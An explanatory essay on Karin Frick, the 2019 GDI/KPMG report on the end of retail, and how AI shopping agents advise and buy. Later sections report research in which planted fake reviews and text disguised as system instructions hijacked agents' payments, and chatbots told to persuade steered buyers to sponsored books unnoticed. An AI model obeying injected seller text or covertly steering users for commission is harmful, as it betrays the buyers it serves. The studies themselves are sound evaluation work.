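# Karin Frick on algorithms, personalisation and the future of shopping

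## Who is Karin Frick, and what does she forecast for retail?

Karin Frick (born 1960) is an economist and futures researcher who spent most of her career at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute (GDI), a think tank in Rüschlikon, near Zurich, with close ties to the Swiss retail cooperative Migros. She studies how technology affects consumers and the companies that sell to them. In 2019 she and three co-authors forecast that data and artificial intelligence would take over much of what shops do, and that machines would make many purchases for people.

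The forecast builds on techniques that online shops already use. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer runs; in retail it ranks, recommends, prices or orders goods. Personalisation means fitting offers, advice or prices to one person using data about them. For example, a web shop's algorithm personalises its ranking when it uses a new parent's earlier purchases to put nappies at the top of the page.

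Most of the retail forecast comes from the 2019 report, which Frick signed with her three co-authors, so she may not have written a particular line herself. Her remarks on power and manipulation mostly come from interviews she gave alone, and her co-authors may not share the views in them.

### Career and outlook

Frick grew up in Liechtenstein and studied at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. She joined the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute (GDI) in 1986, according to the institute's *Karin Frick on 30 years of trend research at the GDI* (2025), and edited its magazine, *GDI Impuls*. She recalled that she especially valued being present at the start of developments that were "not yet commercially interesting". She was later managing director of swissfuture, the Swiss Society for Futures Studies, and Head of Think Tank at GDI, according to *Looking ahead to the future*, an interview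 by the Swiss private bank Globalance. By November 2024 she was Principal Researcher and had served more than 20 years on the institute's executive board, according to *Is artificial intelligence outstripping us?* (2024), an interview by the insurer elipsLife.

Frick has since left GDI, which published its farewell to her in January 2025, so profiles that still give her GDI title are out of date. *Jahresbericht*, the 2025 annual report of the Liechtenstein think tank Zukunft.li by Goop, Hosp and colleagues, lists her on the think tank's board as a freelance futures researcher.

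Frick is more cautious about prediction than the 2019 report's title might suggest. She told elipsLife that the future is unpredictable, "a field of possibilities", but rarely comes as a surprise, because it grows out of earlier developments and decisions. She added that new technologies usually take decades to become established. She judges whether a technology will succeed by whether people use it, and she expects them to use whatever is convenient. "Convenience is king", she told Bhend in *Interview with Karin Frick*, which the consultancy PwC published. She says older habits survive as niches, such as riding horses, lighting candles at dinner and, more recently, listening to vinyl records again.

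### GDI, Migros and KPMG

Gottlieb Duttweiler founded Migros in 1925 and turned it into a cooperative in 1941. In 1946 he and his wife Adele gave their estate at Rüschlikon to a foundation, whose deed expressed the wish for a research institute on the land. The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute (GDI) opened there in 1963, the year after his death. It dealt with retail from the start, holding a meeting on late shop opening in 1964 and another on cashless payment in 1969, according to its short history, *Geschichte*.

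The institute earns money by selling research, innovation and leadership services and renting out its rooms. It also receives support from the Migros Culture Percentage, a voluntary programme through which the Migros cooperatives pay for culture, education and similar causes. The programme spent 121.7 million Swiss francs in 2025, only part of which went to GDI. Migros names GDI among its permanent institutions, along with a museum of contemporary art and a chain of adult-education schools.

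Migros' *The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute* describes GDI as an independent think tank, as does GDI itself. Its researchers may well write independently, but GDI is organisationally close to Migros, which lists it among its own foundations in its 2025 annual report, with 55 employees. The list also names David Bosshart, the report's first author and GDI's director from 1999 to 2020, as chairman of the G. und A. Duttweiler Foundation.

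Migros pays for research into the disappearance of retail because it has a great deal to lose if shopping changes and it notices late. Even an exaggerated early warning is therefore worth something to it. Migros employed an average of 91,689 people in 2025, more than any other private employer in Switzerland. It is still working out how to sell online, and in September 2026 it announced that a separate "Online Retail" unit would run that business (Meier, 2026, *Migros stellt sich im Online-Geschäft neu auf*).

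KPMG, the audit and advisory firm that published the report with GDI, has a more obvious interest because it sells advice, and retailers who believe their trade is about to dissolve are more likely to buy it. GDI is in a similar position, since it offers companies studies, conferences and strategy work in its three fields of retail, food and health. These incentives favour a dramatic forecast, and neither firm faces a penalty if shops are still open in 2050. The incentives do not make the forecast wrong, however, and GDI's researchers did not write what a patron with a large chain of shops would most like to hear.

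### The argument of the 2019 report

Bosshart, Frick, Stephan Fetsch (then KPMG's head of retail) and Holger Wildgrube wrote the report, which appeared in German and English as GDI study no. 46. The table of contents doesn't list authors for individual chapters.

Bosshart, Frick and colleagues (2019) open *The End of Consumption as We Know It* with a line they attribute to Bill Gates in 1994, that banking is necessary and banks are not, and apply it to shops. Their model case is music, which people once bought in shops on records and CDs and now stream. They point out that demand for music survived and the business is healthy, but the music stores have gone. They expect other trades to follow the same pattern.

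The next step in the argument is that consumers in Western societies already have more goods than they need, a condition that Bosshart, Frick and colleagues (2019) call "Peak Stuff" in *Das Ende des Konsums*, the German edition. A person with a full wardrobe gains little from another coat and may prefer cheap access to services and experiences, so value moves from owning things to using them. This step is weaker than the first. Having enough goods explains why people might stop accumulating them, but households still need to replace worn-out coats and buy more food.

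If value lies in the use and the experience, companies earn less by moving goods from factory to shelf and more by knowing what people want and when. The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Magic Commerce* (2019), an excerpt from the report, warns retailers that "if you only control the flow of goods, you will lose." The advantage goes to companies that control the flow of information. A company that first learns what a customer wants can choose the supplier, leaving suppliers to compete on price for an order they did not generate. *Magic Commerce* also asks whether humans or machines will decide what people buy. It forecasts that the business models of the past 150 years will become obsolete, but notes that many new ones are emerging.

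From this, Bosshart and colleagues develop the idea of data wealth (*Datenreichtum*), the advantage of those who hold much data and can make use of it. They describe anyone who cannot turn data into money and develop further as data-poor, so a chain with millions of customer records that it never analyses would count as poor. Sales at data-poor businesses shrink while the costs of an industrial-era business stay the same, until revenue no longer covers them.

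In her interview with Globalance, Frick explains why such an advantage might grow. More data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who provide more data. The data also attracts talented staff, who improve the product further. This loop is plausible, but its strength depends on how much additional data improves the product. For example, a grocer with five years of data on a household's shopping may learn little from a sixth year.

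### How far the music comparison carries

Streaming could replace the record shop because an extra copy of a song costs almost nothing and one person's listening doesn't stop anyone else from listening. Frick makes the second point herself when she tells Globalance that one person can consume a digital good while it stays available to everyone else. She extends this to virtually all the products that people now regard as exclusive, as they once regarded CDs, and holds that people can use such products without owning them.

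A loaf of bread has neither property. Every loaf needs flour, an oven and a van, and whoever eats it leaves nothing for the next person. Its use cannot be separated from its ownership, because eating it destroys it. The comparison holds better for a power drill or a car, which people can share instead of each owning one. Even so, only one person can use a drill at a time, and somebody has to store, repair and deliver it.

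The authors grant that people will still have basic physical needs that only goods can meet. In the English summary, they apply the music pattern "notably" to department stores. The pattern fits department stores better than supermarkets, because department stores sell many things that their customers already own in quantity.

For physical goods, Bosshart and colleagues rely on two other technologies, 3D printing and neurotechnology (devices that connect to the brain). A household could download a design as it would a song and print the object at home, so only the raw material would need delivery. They also expect most people to have a direct wireless link between brain and computer, so that the brain becomes the point of sale and people buy synthetic experiences, memories and dreams. In the foreword, Fetsch writes of a "synthetic substitution" of physical consumption. The boldest reading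 of the title depends on neurotechnology. Without it, the streaming model covers digital goods and some shareable ones but not the weekly shop, even with better recommendation algorithms.

The music case also supports a weaker claim than the subtitle, *When data makes retail superfluous*. According to the German summary, streaming almost wiped out the function of the retailer. But Spotify now performs that function. It assembles the catalogue, suggests what to hear next, takes the customer's money and passes a share on to the musicians. The shop and its stock disappeared, and the middleman changed. The English wording, that distribution platforms or technology companies will take the place of "retail", is close to this reading. This reading also fits the line about banks, in that retailing stays necessary even though today's retailers may not be.

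On that narrower reading, the comparison does apply to the loaf of bread. A shop does physical work, such as storing goods and handing them over, and informational work, such as choosing what to stock, advising customers, setting prices and taking payment. Software can do the informational work for bread about as well as for songs. Bread still has to be baked and delivered, but a shelf display can't influence the purchase if a program has already placed the order.

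### What kind of claim this is

The report is a study of five scenarios for retail, ranging from algorithms that decide on purchases to old-fashioned shopping with a human touch. Bosshart and colleagues reject statistical forecasting, which would extend a measured series, such as the online share of sales, and attach a margin of error. In their view, picturing the future as a steady rise in online sales, with a certain number of shops closing as a result, falls far short. The scenarios cannot all become the dominant way to shop, so together they map possibilities, much like the "field" that Frick described to elipsLife.

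The study's tone is less cautious than its method, and its summary uses "will" where "could" would be safer. But in the foreword, which he signs alone, Fetsch says that publishing such a study is probably daring, that its conclusions came from years of speculative conversations, and that any picture of the future now has "a considerable chance" of being wrong. He presents the study as a prompt for thought and says the authors deliberately left out the questions it raises for individuals and society.

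The timing is even less precise. The German summary says that not much will remain of products, shops and retail as people now know them in three decades, or by about 2049. *No “Either Or”* (2019), an excerpt that the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute published in May of that year, has nearly the same sentence but gives the date as "by the end of the 21st century", about fifty years later. The summary also calls the length of the transition hard to estimate, and the excerpt says that nobody knows it and describes its view of the direction as an "educated guess".

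So a busy high street in late 2026, seven years into the shorter period, does not refute the forecast. Readers can check its direction and speed by looking at whether people hand more of their buying to software, whether they give up owning things they could borrow or stream, and whether companies with a lot of data take business from those with many shops.

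## How would machines come to do the buying?

The last chapter of the 2019 report sketches five ways people might shop, each in a page or two. Bosshart and colleagues give software the leading role in three of them: Magic Commerce, AI Commerce and Silent Commerce. Romantic Commerce keeps shopping analogue, and Platform Commerce mixes people and machines.

### The five scenarios

Magic Commerce is the "(presumed) end" of retail's current evolution. Artificial intelligence plays the fairy godmother. A person expresses a wish, or merely thinks it, and the thing appears. If the person can't afford it or doesn't feel like choosing, a virtual version appears instead, and by then the difference will no longer matter. GDI's published excerpt lists the steps towards this: predictive modelling (estimating from past data what someone will want), new ways of communicating with machines, automated customer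 service, and machine learning that controls the supply chain. All of these already exist in some form. Granting a wish that someone has only thought is much further off, because it would need the brain-computer links that the report also forecasts.

Silent Commerce is a more practical scenario based on calm technology, which is designed to stay in the background and require as little attention as possible. In the excerpt on this scenario, GDI (2019) describes machines handling a growing share of everyday purchases between themselves, as they already did with many payments. Its example was Amazon Go, a shop that customers could leave without stopping to pay.

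Their longer example is a person who wants a cup of hot chocolate made only with fair-trade cocoa. The person's digital assistant (software that takes requests in ordinary language and advises or acts for its user) contacts the assistants of nearby cafés that offer it. It checks the user's other conditions, such as no child labour, equal pay for women and men, and payment in a preferred currency. If several cafés qualify, the assistant puts the order out to bid and accepts the best offer. The user gets the chocolate without seeing any of these steps.

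In this example, the wish for a hot chocolate still came from the person. The assistant took over the search, the haggling and the choice of café. It had to rely on what the cafés' software reported, because it could not check for itself whether a café pays women and men equally. Somebody would have to certify such claims and keep the certificates accurate.

AI Commerce has the subtitle "when algorithms decide on consumption", so software decides what to buy as well as buying it. The German digital-industry association BVDW has since used the same name for a change it sees under way. In BVDW's *AI Commerce* (2026), AI systems now rank options and make decisions as well as support shoppers, from product search to purchase.

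The subtitle of *Romantic Commerce* promises analogue consumption with a "human touch", and there is evidence that people want it. According to GDI's *Proximity as a success factor in retail* (2025), 64% of consumers say technology cannot replace personal advice in a store, and 40% say they would boycott shops without staff. In support, GDI cites its study *Smart and Human* (2025), which included a representative survey of more than 3,000 consumers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. But survey answers about boycotts are a poor guide to what people do when the only shop open has no staff.

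Platform Commerce is subtitled a "human-machine mix". The scenarios might also arrive one after another. In its excerpt on the "vireal" future, the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute describes a transition that starts with connected products that communicate unnoticed, and then adds a virtual world of products that configure themselves to people's requests. In that order, something like Silent Commerce would come well before the fairy godmother.

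### Four stages of delegation

A household could hand over a purchase to software in stages, and is unlikely to jump straight from a web shop to an invisible auction. The software would first recommend a product, then prepare a basket, then order once the buyer approves, and finally order unasked. In the last two stages the software is a machine buyer, meaning that it chooses and orders goods for a person, with or without asking first.

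*Algorithmic Consumers*, by the University of Haifa legal scholars Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), makes a similar distinction. Flight-comparison and rating sites inform a choice that the consumer still makes, while newer algorithms make the choice and carry it out. Gal and Elkin-Koren divide the work into collecting data, analysing it to find preferences and options, deciding, and executing the deal, which includes negotiating, signing the contract, paying and arranging delivery.

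The table follows an imaginary household that is running out of washing powder. It is an illustration, not a real case.

| Stage | What the software does | Data it needs | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Suggests two or three powders when someone asks | Products and prices, perhaps past purchases and a skin allergy | To read the personal data it uses |
| Preparing a basket | Estimates that the powder is low and adds a packet to the weekly shop | Purchase history or a count of washes, usual shop and pack size | To log in to the shop account and change the basket |
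| Ordering after approval | Shows the packet, price and delivery date, and buys when someone agrees | Address, payment details, delivery times | To pay for this one order |
| Ordering unasked | Buys when about five washes remain, then informs the household | A running estimate of the stock, and news of holidays or a new baby | To spend repeatedly, within limits on product, price and frequency |

The software needs gradually more data at each stage, but the permissions it needs jump at the third, when it starts to spend money. Before that, a wrong guess wastes only a click. Approval protects buyers only if they look at what they are approving, and Gal and Elkin-Koren expect that most won't, just as people accept online contracts without reading them. After approving forty correct baskets, a household may well approve the forty-first without reading it. It has then reached the fourth stage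 in practice without granting any new permission.

The idea of a machine that orders once the shopper approves is an old one. Gal and Elkin-Koren describe two projects at the MIT Media Lab from 2000 to 2002 in which a shopper set preferences for price, warranty or the manufacturer's reputation. The system negotiated with sellers and alerted the shopper when it had a deal, which the shopper then had to confirm. This kind of buying became available to a much larger public on 29 September 2025, when OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol that let people buy from Etsy inside a ChatGPT conversation. *OpenAI Slipped Shopping Into 800 Million ChatGPT Users' Chats* (2025), a ScheerPost article by marketing researchers, gives the example of a user shopping for flowers, who sees the arrangements in the chat and taps "Buy now".

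Gal and Elkin-Koren give an example of a machine ordering unasked that is very close to the washing powder one. They write that consumers could already buy a Samsung washing machine that used IBM technology to reorder detergent, pay for it and then notify the owner by smartphone. However, the news story in their footnote was about a "proof of concept", which is a demonstration rather than a product on sale.

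They also describe an art project that shows why a spending limit is not enough. For an exhibition in St. Gallen in 2015, artists gave software called the Random Darknet Shopper 100 dollars a week to spend on anonymous online black markets. It had the goods posted to the artists, who did not know what was coming. The purchases included ten ecstasy pills, a fake Louis Vuitton handbag and a baseball cap with a hidden camera. The artists limited the software's spending but left the choice of goods open, which was the point of the work. A household would want to specify what the software could buy as well as how much it could spend.

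Even a well-specified permission doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Trendreport Künstliche Intelligenz im Handel* (2026), agents that handle a whole purchase were still a long way off because of open technical and legal questions about payment and returns, though a year might be enough to solve them. Frick told elipsLife in 2024 that it was unresolved who is liable if a chatbot's information causes a customer major financial losses. She was speaking of bad advice, but if software has also placed the order, the household, the shop and the assistant's supplier can each blame another for an unwanted order.

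A household would buy washing powder differently in each of the five scenarios. In Silent Commerce, the washing machine reports that stock is low, the household's assistant invites bids from shops that sell an unperfumed powder, and the packet arrives at the door. In AI Commerce, an algorithm decides on the purchase. In Romantic Commerce, someone walks to a shop and asks the person behind the counter. In Platform Commerce, software might detect the shortage and a person might pick the brand. In Magic Commerce, wishing for powder is enough.

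For washing powder, the silent version seems an obvious improvement, because few people enjoy buying it. Gal and Elkin-Koren similarly suggest that even keen shoppers may want to leave pet food to an algorithm, but they doubt that most people would let one choose a wedding ring. One household could therefore live in several scenarios at once, depending on what it is buying. According to another GDI figure, only 13% of consumers would delegate their entire shopping to an AI. The other 87% would include anyone who would gladly hand over the washing powder and toilet paper but not the clothes.

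### Surprise and obedience

Bosshart and colleagues hold that a good assistant must surprise people, although nobody wants surprises when buying routine goods such as washing powder. According to the Magic Commerce excerpt from GDI, in a society of abundance, fulfilling wishes matters less and serendipity, the happy chance of finding something one wasn't looking for, matters more. People will soon take it for granted that an assistant does what they ask. To stay interesting, it will also have to challenge its users and help them surpass their own expectations.

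Companies also have a commercial reason for this. People who already own enough have few wishes left to state, so a company that waits to be asked will sell them little. An assistant that only carries out orders is also easy to replace with another that does the same.

Software learns what people like largely from what they have already bought. Gal and Elkin-Koren quote the view that algorithms "embody a profound deference to precedent", and they expect demand to become more repetitive when algorithms set it. If a household once bought lavender powder because the shop had nothing else, its assistant may order lavender again and then count that order as further evidence that the household likes it. An algorithm might even learn that a consumer sometimes breaks her habits and wears pink and orange for a day, without being able to tell which day. Adding random choices, like those with which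 the Random Darknet Shopper surprised its owners every week, doesn't solve the problem of timing.

It is also unclear which of a shopper's wishes an obedient assistant should follow. Gal and Elkin-Koren imagine a consumer who thinks she spends most of her budget on healthy food but spends a lot on chocolate. An assistant could order vegetables because of what she says, order chocolate because of what she buys, or try to help her surpass her expectations, perhaps by suggesting a cooking course. Each would serve her in some sense, and more data about her would not settle which she would prefer, so either she has to say or the assistant's designer chooses for her.

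The stages of delegation ease part of this tension. A surprising recommendation wastes only a few seconds if it is wrong, whereas a surprising order has to be sent back. Surprise therefore suits the first stage, while the fourth suits goods that people want to stop thinking about. Magic Commerce and Silent Commerce need almost opposite behaviour from an assistant. One that served both would have to identify which purchases its user finds boring, and would need a way to show that its surprising suggestions were not advertisements.

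### Software on both sides of the counter

Five years after the report, Frick applied the machine-to-machine idea to companies. In GDI's *"Self-thought" will become a quality feature* (2024), she said that a growing proportion of business relationships can run directly between machines. Her example was a shoe factory that can "in a sense" automate everything from design, buying materials and contracts to production and marketing. She added that machines will do everything they can do, while people concentrate on work that calls for human skills.

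The last claim is too strong, since a machine may be able to do a job and still be more expensive or less welcome than a person. But the factory is a good example, and in one respect an easier one than the household. A factory already records its stock, lists the materials it needs and has someone authorised to sign for them, while most families keep no list of what they have at home.

Frick suspects that people will come to treat AI like electricity, which they notice only when it fails. This is very close to the idea of calm technology. A household with a reliable machine buyer would not think about washing powder until a packet failed to arrive.

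Frick also expects sellers to use more AI sales bots, chatbots that answer customers directly and adapt to their language and mood. She thinks they will matter most where people need a lot of advice, as with money, nutrition or travel, and she says companies can now offer every customer the personal advice they once kept for premium customers. This is plausible because one more conversation costs a company far less with a chatbot than with an adviser.

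It is less certain that everyone will get equally good advice, since a shop's bot works for the shop. Frick also argues that AI can reduce inequality of information, so that both parties negotiate on more equal terms. That argument is stronger for an assistant on the buyer's side than for a bot that can read the customer's mood while the customer doesn't know the shop's margins.

Shoppers seem willing to try such advice. KPMG's *Consumer Snapshot* (2026), produced with the retail research institute EHI, reports that very few people reject AI-supported advice and that no younger people do. KPMG adds that such advice can reduce uncertainty and abandoned purchases when the product range is complex, and that it works best when it is voluntary and explains how it compares products. This is compatible with the 64% who told GDI that technology cannot replace personal advice in a store, since a person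 can welcome a chatbot's help at other times and still want to talk to a human in the shop.

### Search costs, bargaining power and competition

*Algorithmic Consumers* adds an account of what happens to prices and market power when many people buy this way. The simplest effect is lower search costs, meaning less time and trouble spent finding a good offer. Gal and Elkin-Koren imagine a consumer who would spend up to two hours looking for the best deal. In that time she can compare a small number of offers herself, while an algorithm can compare vastly more. It can also check the contract terms and read offers in languages she doesn't know. Farecast, an early example, predicted changes in air fares with over 70% accuracy by analysing fifty billion earlier data points.

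The saving on one packet of washing powder is too small for a person to spend much effort on, but software can look for it anyway. If many buyers use such software, suppliers have more reason to offer fair contract terms, because the software reads terms that shoppers usually don't. Suppliers also gain less from the colour of the box and more from publishing facts that an algorithm can compare. People who shop by hand would benefit from some of these changes too. Suppliers will also look for weaknesses in the buying software, and Gal and Elkin-Koren foresee an "algorithm war" in which each side tries to exploit the other's.

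Buyers gain bargaining power when algorithms pool their orders. A thousand households that buy powder together can ask for a discount that none of them would get alone. Pooling also hides individual buyers, so a seller can no longer tell who would pay more. Gal and Elkin-Koren give the example of a seller who might charge a professor more than a student for a law book. In a group both pay the same price, which may be lower for everyone, or the student may lose a discount.

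Such groups could also become too strong. US antitrust agencies had presumed that joint buying was good for competition if a group accounted for less than 35% of a product's sales, and Gal and Elkin-Koren warn that algorithmic groups might pass that limit. A large buying group would also keep knowledge about customers from sellers and leave it with whoever runs the group. This complicates the 2019 report's forecast about data wealth, in which Bosshart and colleagues expect the advantage to go to companies that know their customers.

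The operator of the algorithm may then keep much of the gain. The household's share depends on how easily it could switch to a rival, and switching gets harder as the assistant builds up a personal history that the household cannot take along. A few large companies also control the phones, app stores and search engines through which a new assistant would have to reach its users, and they have a strong incentive to promote their own assistants. Gal and Elkin-Koren cite other legal scholars, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who think these companies will inevitably control the buying software.

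Gal and Elkin-Koren are less pessimistic about the long run, because the useful data may move from the internet into household appliances, and one company would struggle to control all the sensors. The washing machine's maker, for example, would know that a household was running low on washing powder before any search engine did. They concede that whoever connects the appliances to one another could become the next gatekeeper.

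The same choice has come up again with current shopping agents. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* contrasts agents that a platform provides with agents that work across platforms. A platform's own agent has better access to the platform's data and features, but it may never show a competitor's product, even one that would suit the buyer better. Most users would find the agent helpful without realising that anything was missing.

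## What happens to consumer choice when algorithms advise and buy?

Companies that know their customers intimately may also gain much power over them. In the foreword to the 2019 report by Bosshart and colleagues, KPMG's Stephan Fetsch foresees online platforms whose relationships with their users tend towards monopoly and are more intense and intimate than any before. Bosshart and colleagues left aside what this would mean for individuals and society. The table of contents lists a short chapter on society amid a surplus of data, but the summary describes data as an advantage for companies and does not mention what a buyer might lose.

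Frick takes up some of these questions in her interviews. They bear on consumer autonomy and manipulation. Autonomy is a buyer's ability to choose for their own reasons, knowing the alternatives and who is influencing the choice. Manipulation is steering a choice by hidden influence or by exploiting a weakness, instead of by giving reasons. A household that lets a machine choose its washing powder gives up a choice, but nobody has manipulated it. The household is manipulated if the machine picks a more expensive powder because the manufacturer pays for the order, while the household believes it is getting the best buy.

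### Convenience, invisibility and control of data

Frick told Globalance that hardly anyone wants to go without electricity, a washing machine or a smartphone for long. If people also put convenience first when they shop, and notice the software only when it fails, they will let it buy things for them to save effort and then think less and less about how it makes those purchases.

Frick's comparison of AI with electricity is too reassuring when applied to shopping assistants, whose failures can be harder to notice than a power cut. If an assistant orders an overpriced washing powder, the packet still arrives and the clothes come out clean, so nobody looks into it.

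Frick thinks human development depends more on who controls the data than on how digital a product is. She expects the feedback loop between data and better products to shape society as well as markets. A narrow upper class would run the system and a broad middle class would adapt to it. The system would keep a growing lower class docile, and a few outsiders would withdraw from it as far as they could.

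One sentence in the English interview contradicts this. According to that sentence, social hierarchies harden when companies have less control over data, whereas in the loop companies gain power by controlling it. Frick may have meant that hierarchies harden when there is less control over the companies' data, but this is a guess. The interview is undated, but it gives the scientist James Lovelock's age as 100, which suggests 2019 or 2020.

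The loop explains why one company might pull ahead of its rivals, but not why its customers would divide into Frick's two classes, one docile and one adaptable. One possible link, which she does not mention, is that wealthier people might pay for an assistant that works only for them, while everyone else uses a free one funded by sellers.

There is better evidence that companies get their data cheaply. Wertenbroch (2021), in *Marketing-Automatisierung*, describes an experiment in which 140 people valued three hours of their location data. On average, they put it at £45.12 when selling it for money but at £36.76 when exchanging it for goods, which is the kind of deal free online services rely on.

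Companies also have a reason to learn about their customers even when this doesn't improve the product, because they can use the data to set individual prices. Wertenbroch reports that the recruitment site ZipRecruiter found it could raise profits by more than 80% if it replaced its uniform price with prices set by an algorithm from over a hundred facts about each customer. Customers who could pay little might gain from such pricing, but those willing to pay more would probably lose. ZipRecruiter sells to employers, so a grocer could not expect the same gain.

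### Frick's remedies

In 2024 Frick told GDI that, at best, AI would make people less dependent on experts and others who have power because they know more. At worst, she said, people would feel increasingly powerless and manipulated by systems they do not understand. Both could happen to the same shopper, who might no longer need a salesperson's knowledge of washing machines but might depend on an assistant without understanding how it ranks them.

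Later that year she told elipsLife that AI could become a "mega black box" that makes many decisions, and that somebody will always want to control it. She also thought that software is more enticing in human form, which increases the risk of manipulation. People therefore need to know to whom they are delegating decisions.

Her remedies are mostly general. She wants regulation to become stricter as the risk rises, as it does for nuclear power and biotechnology. She compares the approval of AI with that of drugs, whose makers must show that the drugs have no serious side effects. She expects people to be able to prove where images, text and videos come from, as they can with food. She also warns that unsettled liability will hold back AI in some industries. In her interview with Bhend, she said that society should set the limits of a technology rather than a few corporations, and that regulation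 should define a framework, such as a ban on plastic announced five years ahead, without prescribing solutions.

These remedies suit medical advice better than purchases like washing powder. Risk-based regulation would treat a single grocery order as very low risk, yet an assistant that cost a million households one extra franc a month would cost them 12 million francs a year. Proof of origin could show a shopper that a machine wrote a recommendation without revealing who paid for it. Clear liability rules help buyers who can prove a loss, but that is hard when the product is decent and the statements that persuaded them to buy it were true.

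### How a commission can steer a buyer

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a quiet vacuum cleaner for under 200 francs, and two models qualify.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 120 francs | 180 francs |
| Noise | 66 decibels | 64 decibels |
| Commission | 2%, or 2.40 francs | 10%, or 18 francs |

The assistant replies, correctly, that model B is the quietest in the price range and has good reviews. It describes model A briefly, without mentioning that A is almost as quiet and costs 60 francs less.

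Suppose 70 of 100 buyers would choose A after a neutral comparison. The assistant's operator would earn 70 × 2.40 + 30 × 18 = 708 francs. If the slanted reply moves 30 of those buyers to B, the operator earns 40 × 2.40 + 60 × 18 = 1,176 francs, a gain of 468. Those 30 buyers pay 1,800 francs more in total. Even if the lower noise is worth 10 francs to each of them, they lose 1,500 francs, over three times what the operator gains.

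A notice that the assistant "may earn commission" would be true of both models and wouldn't tell the buyer which one the assistant favours. A uniform commission rate wouldn't solve the problem either. At 5%, the operator earns 6 francs on A and 9 on B, so it still prefers to sell the more expensive one. A fixed fee per sale removes that preference but still rewards selling a new vacuum cleaner to someone who could repair the old one. A subscription paid by the buyer avoids these problems, if enough people will pay for it.

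Commissions have had this effect outside AI. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) writes that American mortgage brokers earned more by steering borrowers to loans with higher interest rates, before millions of people lost their homes in the crisis that began in 2007. He also cites a lawsuit alleging that the shopping app Honey promised to gather coupon codes for its users but applied worse coupons that earned it a kickback. Van Loo thinks people are less wary of an agent than of a shop because the agent seems to be on their side. Disclosing a commission can even increase their trust if they take the disclosure as a sign of honesty and don't know that the law required it.

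A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put a client's interests first, and loyalty is part of it. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm. By that standard, the vacuum cleaner assistant's operator is at fault even before any buyer overpays. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the same duty to a platform that secretly instructs its agent to favour certain sellers, even more expensive ones. The platform can do this in the system prompt, a set of instructions that companies routinely add to what the user types.

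### Mistakes without a sponsor

An assistant can also choose badly when nobody pays it to. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked three AI models to pick a product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, including toilet paper and toothpaste, the researchers created 500 versions of the page with random changes to the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The randomisation let them measure how each of these affected the choice.

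The researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice that gives each product *j* a score *U<sub>j</sub>*. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products, so adding *b* to one product's score multiplies its odds by exp(*b*). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and raises a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 42.6%. The same badge raised a 10% chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9% with GPT-4.1.

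A "Sponsored" tag had the opposite effect, lowering a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. This is reassuring for anyone worried that advertising will sway agents, but a platform that awards its own "Overall Pick" badge could influence them far more than an advertiser could.

A product's position also strongly affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, so buyers get some protection by stating a preference.

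In a simpler test, one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. These mistakes cost the buyer little and became rarer as the price gap grew. Sellers can more systematically exploit how agents respond to product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features, its market share rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. This resembles the "algorithm war" between buyers' and sellers' software that Gal and Elkin-Koren predicted.

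Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, who also favour products at the top of a page, so the results don't show that agents shop worse than humans. AI companies have since replaced all three models, and newer models in the study generally followed instructions better. Yet after one update, Gemini switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. This complicates Frick's comparison with drug approval, because a shopping agent, unlike a drug, may change after it has been tested.

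*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and amenities, and paid. The researchers measured the customer's benefit as the value of the order minus its price, and counted the value as zero if any requested item or amenity was missing. When the customers' agents were given the three best-matching businesses, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

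The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with a longer list of results. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents mostly contacted only a few businesses, even with the offers available to them, whereas Gal and Elkin-Koren expected software to compare far more offers than a person can.

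The agents also accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The hot chocolate example in the 2019 report needs an assistant that waits for bids from several cafés. With agents like these, the café with the fastest software would usually win, and a slower café would have little reason to bid, even if it were better or cheaper.

Models varied widely in their resistance to deception. Bansal and colleagues planted fake awards, invented reviews and text disguised as system instructions in the businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while some attacks diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. A household's exposure to fraud would therefore depend on which model its assistant used, and most buyers would have no reason to know that.

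### Chatbots that sell

The agents in these simulations were meant to serve the customer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when they are not. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page and the others a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

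The detection score in the table measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were really sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
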